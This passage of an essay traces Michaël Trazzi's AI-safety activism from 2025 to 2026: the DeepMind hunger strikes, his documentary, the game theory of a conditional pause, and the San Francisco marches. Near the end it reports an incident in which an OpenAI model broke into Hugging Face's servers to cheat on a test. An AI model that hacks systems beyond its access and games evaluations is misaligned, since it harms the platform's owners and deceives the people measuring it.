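One commenter had talked to Trazzi in person before the strike and told him that the game theory did not work. He argued that DeepMind should ignore Trazzi if he was unwilling to die, and should still ignore him if he did die, which would make the world worse because Trazzi could do more good alive. The commenter did not expect Trazzi to let himself come to serious harm. He also wrote that Sheremet's promise to stay for one to three weeks was plainly not a threat to starve to death.

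This seems correct as an account of coercion, and none of the replies refuted it. The strike's defenders mostly said that it was never meant to coerce anyone. A person who suffers on purpose makes others wonder why, and some of them will look into the reasons. On this view, the fast was a way to show sincerity, because an insincere person would not bother to do it. A week without food is a real hardship even if the striker does not intend to die. The defenders thought that people first had to be able to discuss extinction from AI in public without sounding absurd, and that almost any attention that was not hostile would help.

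Samin doubted that a hunger strike was the right signal. He argued that it shows people that somebody is very frightened of AI, when they need to hear that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why. He expected it to push the cause further to the margins. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic predicted that Reichstadter's strike would reach almost nobody outside circles that already agreed with him.

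That prediction was wrong. Business Insider, The Verge, The Telegraph, Sky News and Le Monde covered the strikes, and Trazzi gave three interviews in one 24-hour period. Samin's worry about the *kind* of attention was more accurate. The Telegraph called the strikers "Anti-AI Doom Prophets" in its headline. Murrell, who summarised the article for a technology blog, was unpersuaded. She wrote that experts are sceptical of AI wiping out humanity, and that job losses, surveillance and deepfakes might be better things to protest about. She is only one reader, but she reacted as Samin had predicted. But Business Insider also published an essay by Trazzi explaining automated AI research in his own words, an opportunity he probably would not have got by asking.

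He may also not have needed to stop eating to get an audience. His short clips had drawn millions of views that summer at no risk to anyone. The best argument for the strike is that it probably reached a different audience, including journalists and DeepMind staff.

The commenter who had met Trazzi understood his theory of change to be that if he went on strike, other people might too. Sheremet did, and Trazzi said he would not have been there himself without Reichstadter. But recruiting more strikers does not resolve the objection about threats. Another commenter argued that if the newcomers are also unwilling to die, the threat is still empty, and if they are willing, the first striker has drawn them into more danger than he accepted himself. Someone else worried that praising such sacrifices could lead people who were already suicidal to see their deaths as useful. This is a serious problem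 for a plan that depends on imitation, and Trazzi's precautions for his own health did not address it.

Those precautions worked for Trazzi. He told Samin that he was monitoring his health, that medics at nearby King's Cross were willing to help, and that he thought the strike was relatively safe so far. Within days he was faint and doctors had told him to stop, and he did. Samin was right that the risk was real, though Trazzi never came close to the martyrdom Samin was mainly warning against.

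Samin was probably too confident about the tactic in general. One commenter had reviewed the research on large nonviolent protests and was about 90% confident that they work, although many people had assured him that they were useless. He thought hunger strikes were too different for him to judge either way. Samin agreed that mass protest can work but maintained that hunger strikes suit other circumstances. Neither cited research on hunger strikes by a handful of people against a company, so the question remained open.

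The tactic reappeared in late November 2025, when Elliot Callender began a fast outside Anthropic (TechSpot, *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*, 2026). He listed eight conditions and said he would stop if any one of them was met, which partly satisfies Samin's requirement of a demand that the target might grant. But few others have followed. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, found a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency about the danger and their openness to drastic measures.

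### The film

During the exchange, Trazzi told Samin he would be happy to discuss it again at the end of the year. Samin said he would somewhat change his mind if any of the coverage went viral in the US with a good message, and invited Trazzi to post predictions in advance. Trazzi responded with a 22-minute documentary, released on YouTube on 8 January 2026 with a premiere and a question session with Reichstadter in San Francisco. In the accompanying post, *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (2026), he called the film the best follow-up he could give Samin on why he had gone on strike and what impact it had. The post lists several outlets that covered the strike but gives no audience figures, so it does not show that the coverage met Samin's condition.

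Trazzi and a small team made the film over three months. Its budget was $13,500, including about $8,000 for editing, and Manifund and a private donor covered $4,500. Viewers watched for 2,600 hours, almost the same as for the SB 1047 film, although the new film had more than four times as many views. The average view lasted under two minutes, about a quarter of the earlier film's average.

In *Documentary Screening At Mox*, his announcement of the premiere, Trazzi wrote that the protest lasted more than 30 days, drew international press, won support from DeepMind employees and "even forced a public response from Google DeepMind". The press coverage is documented. The 30 days refer to Reichstadter's strike, since the London strike ended after little more than two weeks. The "public response" appears to be DeepMind's general statement to the press, a modest result given that the company routinely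 answers journalists.

Trazzi made a larger claim on the film's Manifund page, *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*. He wrote that the film's main impact was Hassabis saying, a couple of weeks after its release, that he would pause if everyone else did. Trazzi's friends at DeepMind had sent him comments about the film, so he assumed that people inside the company had watched it and that it had either put pressure on Hassabis or prompted the journalist's question. The timing fits, and a film that circulated among employees could have had either effect. But Trazzi had chosen the demand because it matched what Hassabis was already saying about safety, so Hassabis might well have given the same answer to anyone who asked.

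## The 2026 marches and the argument for a conditional pause

In 2026 Trazzi took the demand he had made of Hassabis to the other leading AI companies. He still feared automated AI research most. During the hunger strike, he had said it would probably arrive before 2030.

A calculation he posted on LessWrong, apparently in December 2025, points to similar dates. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of the tasks, timed on skilled people, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had just released, had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate. Trazzi assumed that the horizon would double every five months, an estimate he took from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. By his calculation, five doublings would bring it to about 154 hours, roughly a working month, in January 2028.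 The starting horizon is shorter at an 80% success rate, so he counted eight doublings and arrived at April 2029. These dates are not quite personal forecasts, because he was extending someone else's trend.

Trazzi gives no probability of catastrophe in his announcements of the marches. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, quotes him as saying that self-improving AI could cause human extinction and that the heads of the companies agree the risk is real. Hubinger, a guest on his podcast in 2024, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

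A suggestion Trazzi made on LessWrong also helps explain why he protests instead of returning to research. He suggested that people in AI safety divide mainly over which task looks hopeless. Some try to make superintelligence safe because they think nobody can stop the race, while others try to stop the race because they think nobody can build superintelligence safely during one. Trazzi has worked on stopping the race since 2025.

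### How the promise is supposed to work

The argument for a conditional pause starts from the companies' own excuse that none of them can stop alone. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training if its models passed a certain threshold and it could not be certain they would be safe. According to Semafor, an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

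Trazzi therefore asks for a promise that no company has to carry out alone. Stop The AI Race (2026) used its page for the first march to ask each chief executive to commit to a conditional pause, with independent auditors checking compliance. A company gives up little by making the promise, because it can keep building until its competitors stop too. Once every company has promised, they have all agreed in principle to pause, and governments or auditors would have an agreement to enforce. Trazzi told Campbell he thought "we can enforce this pausing of AI" once everyone had agreed.

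An example shows what the promise changes. Two companies can each pause or keep building. The scores are invented, higher is better, and Company A's comes first.

| | B pauses | B keeps building |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A keeps building | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without a promise, A does better by building than by pausing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if B builds. The same is true of B, so both build and score 1, although both would score 3 if they paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios compared the AI labs' situation to one in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

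Now suppose each company binds itself to pause if and only if the other does. Neither can end up stopping alone, so A no longer risks a score of 0, and B can't get 4 by letting A stop first. The only outcomes left are that both pause or both build, and both companies prefer the one where both pause.

However, both companies can also keep their promises by waiting for each other forever, so they need to agree on a date. They also need a way to detect cheating. A company that pretends to pause and builds in secret still gets 4. Suppose the other company discovers this with probability *p* and goes back to building, which leaves both with 1. The expected score from cheating is

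*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 4 = 4 − 3*p*

This is more than the 3 points for an honest pause whenever *p* is below one third. If winning the race were worth 10 points instead of 4, cheating would score higher than pausing honestly unless the chance of discovery was at least 78%.

A company that really believes it could lose control of what it builds might value winning the race at only 2 points, less than a shared pause, and would then have no reason to cheat. Several of the executives talk as if they believe this, but their competitors can't be sure they mean it and would still want to check.

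There are serious proposals for checking compliance with a pause. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, partly by tracking AI chips. Tracking chips is less useful against a company that quietly finds better algorithms. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published in AI Frontiers, proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the labs, where they could walk around and read internal messages and worklogs. This needs no new technology, but each government would have to let the other's inspectors into some of its most valuable companies.

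It is also unclear who has to stop. Trazzi's group has variously said "every other lab in the world" and every other *major* lab. A short list would let a company left off it catch up, but with a long list, one refusal would release everyone. Any useful list would have to include Chinese developers, since their best models were almost level with Western ones by July 2026, as Euronews (2026) reported. American antitrust law might be another obstacle if competitors agreed to hold back products without government approval.

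Katja Grace, another former podcast guest, suspects that people exaggerate how hard it is to coordinate a pause. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asked why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei could not simply agree to pause and then talk to China's leader, given how powerful they are and how dangerous they say AI is. She is probably right that they have not tried very hard. But she treats verification as a detail they could surely work out, while in the example above, whether the agreement holds depends on it.

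### What the executives said

At Davos in January 2026, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would pause if everyone else did. He answered, "I think so," and named international coordination as a main obstacle. Trazzi wrote on LessWrong that Hassabis had "finally agreed".

It was less of a change than that suggests. Hassabis had refused to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause because only the signatories would have stopped and nobody would have monitored them. A pause that includes everyone meets that objection, but not his other one, that chips would keep improving during a long moratorium, so far more people could build dangerous systems afterwards. The link between Chang's question and the hunger strike comes from Trazzi's account. He points out that she asked what the strikers had been asking, but she could have done so without having heard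 of them.

Trazzi's group has given two versions of what Amodei said at Davos. According to its page for the March protest, Amodei said he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. On the page for the next march, Stop The AI Race (2026) said only that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race. The later version is much weaker, and the two were far from the only ones in the race. The March page also quotes Amodei's reason for not slowing down, that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace.

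Anthropic went further in a blog post on 4 June, which warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The company wrote that the world should have the option of a pause. It said that if there were systems for verifying a pause, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" as long as other leading developers verifiably did the same. OpenAI also wrote that it expected coordination, including on slowing down, to become more important.

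Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, objected that a chief executive who "expects" to pause has not committed to it. In the two-company example, a company can't safely stop just because its competitor expects to, since an expectation is a forecast and the competitor would not break its word by continuing.

A commitment is not completely reliable either, since Anthropic abandoned its pledge. Trazzi could reply that Anthropic dropped it because competitors were racing ahead, and that a conditional promise removes this reason. That seems right, but a company under pressure from investors could find other reasons, and a public statement by its chief executive would not stop it from breaking its promise.

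Trazzi has been less strict when assessing his own influence. Grace had argued for pausing as soon as possible, partly because nobody can stop at the exact moment it becomes necessary and partly because a first pause would make later ones easier. Trazzi replied with his theory of change for the marches and counted the statements from Anthropic and OpenAI among the marches' results. He said he had reasons to think the March protest was instrumental in OpenAI's case, but had to keep them private for now. Nobody else can assess those reasons, and Anthropic's post came more than ten weeks after the march. In *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, ControlAI, another campaign group, warned activists about this kind of language and told them not to treat deliberately vague statements as wins.

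### The March and July marches

The other parts of Trazzi's theory were to build a coalition with groups already active on other issues, to get press coverage that would make politicians care, and to keep the question of a pause in public view until chief executives had to answer it.

On 21 March 2026, Stop the AI Race marched from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Trazzi had expected about 140 people and called it the biggest AI safety protest in the US so far. Futurism reported nearly 200, and the group's event page later listed 189 attendees. Campbell, who covered the march for local television, wrote of "dozens". Most of the speakers and partners came from AI safety. They included Nate Soares of MIRI, former podcast guest David Krueger, Berkeley professor Will Fithian and people from PauseAI. QuitGPT and Humans First also took part.

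The group announced the second march for 27 June but held it on 11 July, as "The AI Protest". This time the marchers went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trazzi said 13 groups were involved, and the National Union of Healthcare Workers had joined the coalition. He quoted the blogger Scott Alexander as saying that about half the participants came from "our conspiracy", meaning the AI safety community, and half from the kind of groups that oppose data centres. Crowd estimates ranged from 200 to 400.

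Such a broad coalition also brought other complaints. In *You Should Come to The AI Protest*, Mehta (2026) told readers to expect people worried about data centres' use of water, people who refuse to use AI at all, and people angry about child suicide. He insisted that the march was still about a conditional pause, because advanced AI could make human labour worthless, concentrate power or kill everyone. In his view, if safety people stayed away to avoid the rough slogans, the march would have nothing else to offer.

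Mehta also tried to recruit employees of the companies. He argued that they would not be protesting against their employers, which had already endorsed a slowdown in principle without committing to one. He told those afraid of looking like hypocrites that someone who builds the technology and still asks to slow down is more credible than a nurse or an artist saying the same. He admitted that they might get in trouble at work and suggested that they come in groups, so that the story would be about employees in general. This is a sensible plan for a movement that needs inside support, though the employees would be risking more than other protesters.

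The single demand seems to have stayed clear despite the mixture of causes. The novelist Robin Sloan wrote that he would not have joined a march against AI in general. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026), he praised the protesters for having an objective that companies could conceivably meet, which he thought was rare. He put the crowd, which had a marching band, in the "low hundreds" and found it goofy and polite. He was not sure the danger was as great as the most pessimistic marchers believed. It was enough for him that nobody really understands the technology and that society would need decades to absorb what already exists.

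### After the industry asked for a slowdown

Two and a half weeks later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed it within a day or so, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

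The signatories did not promise to stop, even conditionally, which was less than Trazzi wanted. But they appealed to a government, which can bind companies that would never stop voluntarily, and they asked for the verification tools that his demand relies on. This is close to what Samin had recommended during the hunger strike. Euronews connected the letter with an incident the week before, in which an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. Axios attributed the momentum to a summer of unsettling leaps in capability, and neither explanation involves the marches.

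By early September some companies had temporarily changed their pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Amodei then publicly endorsed a slowdown, a few days before *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) announced the next march.

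Trazzi called the 17 September march a rapid response. He wrote that Amodei and Altman had asked the federal government to step in and it had not answered, so the protesters would turn to the city. They marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and City Hall, calling on San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause on frontier AI development in the city.

This demand fits badly with the earlier one. A pause in San Francisco alone would restrict OpenAI and Anthropic while Google and the Chinese developers carried on, which the conditional pause was meant to avoid. The companies could also move the work, and much of their computing power is already elsewhere. The demand makes more sense as a way to embarrass the federal government than as a policy.

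Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted only about two dozen people at the march, which took place on the last day of Dreamforce, a large technology conference. Trazzi had announced the weekday morning march only two days ahead, so the turnout is weak evidence of whether support had fallen since July. But it illustrates the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's warning, which Mehta had cited, that online organising can produce a big march without the lasting organisation behind older movements.

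Eastman (2026), in a scornful article for the conservative blog Legal Insurrection titled *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, described a "small but vocal contingent" making apocalyptic predictions and put the word "protests" in quotation marks. She was right about the size, but "manufactured" is harder to accept because senior people at the companies had been saying similar things that month.

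On 20 October, Max Blair, an organiser with Stop the AI Race, spoke at another rally outside OpenAI. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) again puts the crowd at about two dozen. A different group, Irreplaceable, had organised the rally. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders had launched Irreplaceable in August, and that day it held rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses to demand that Congress regulate AI. One sign in San Francisco read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".
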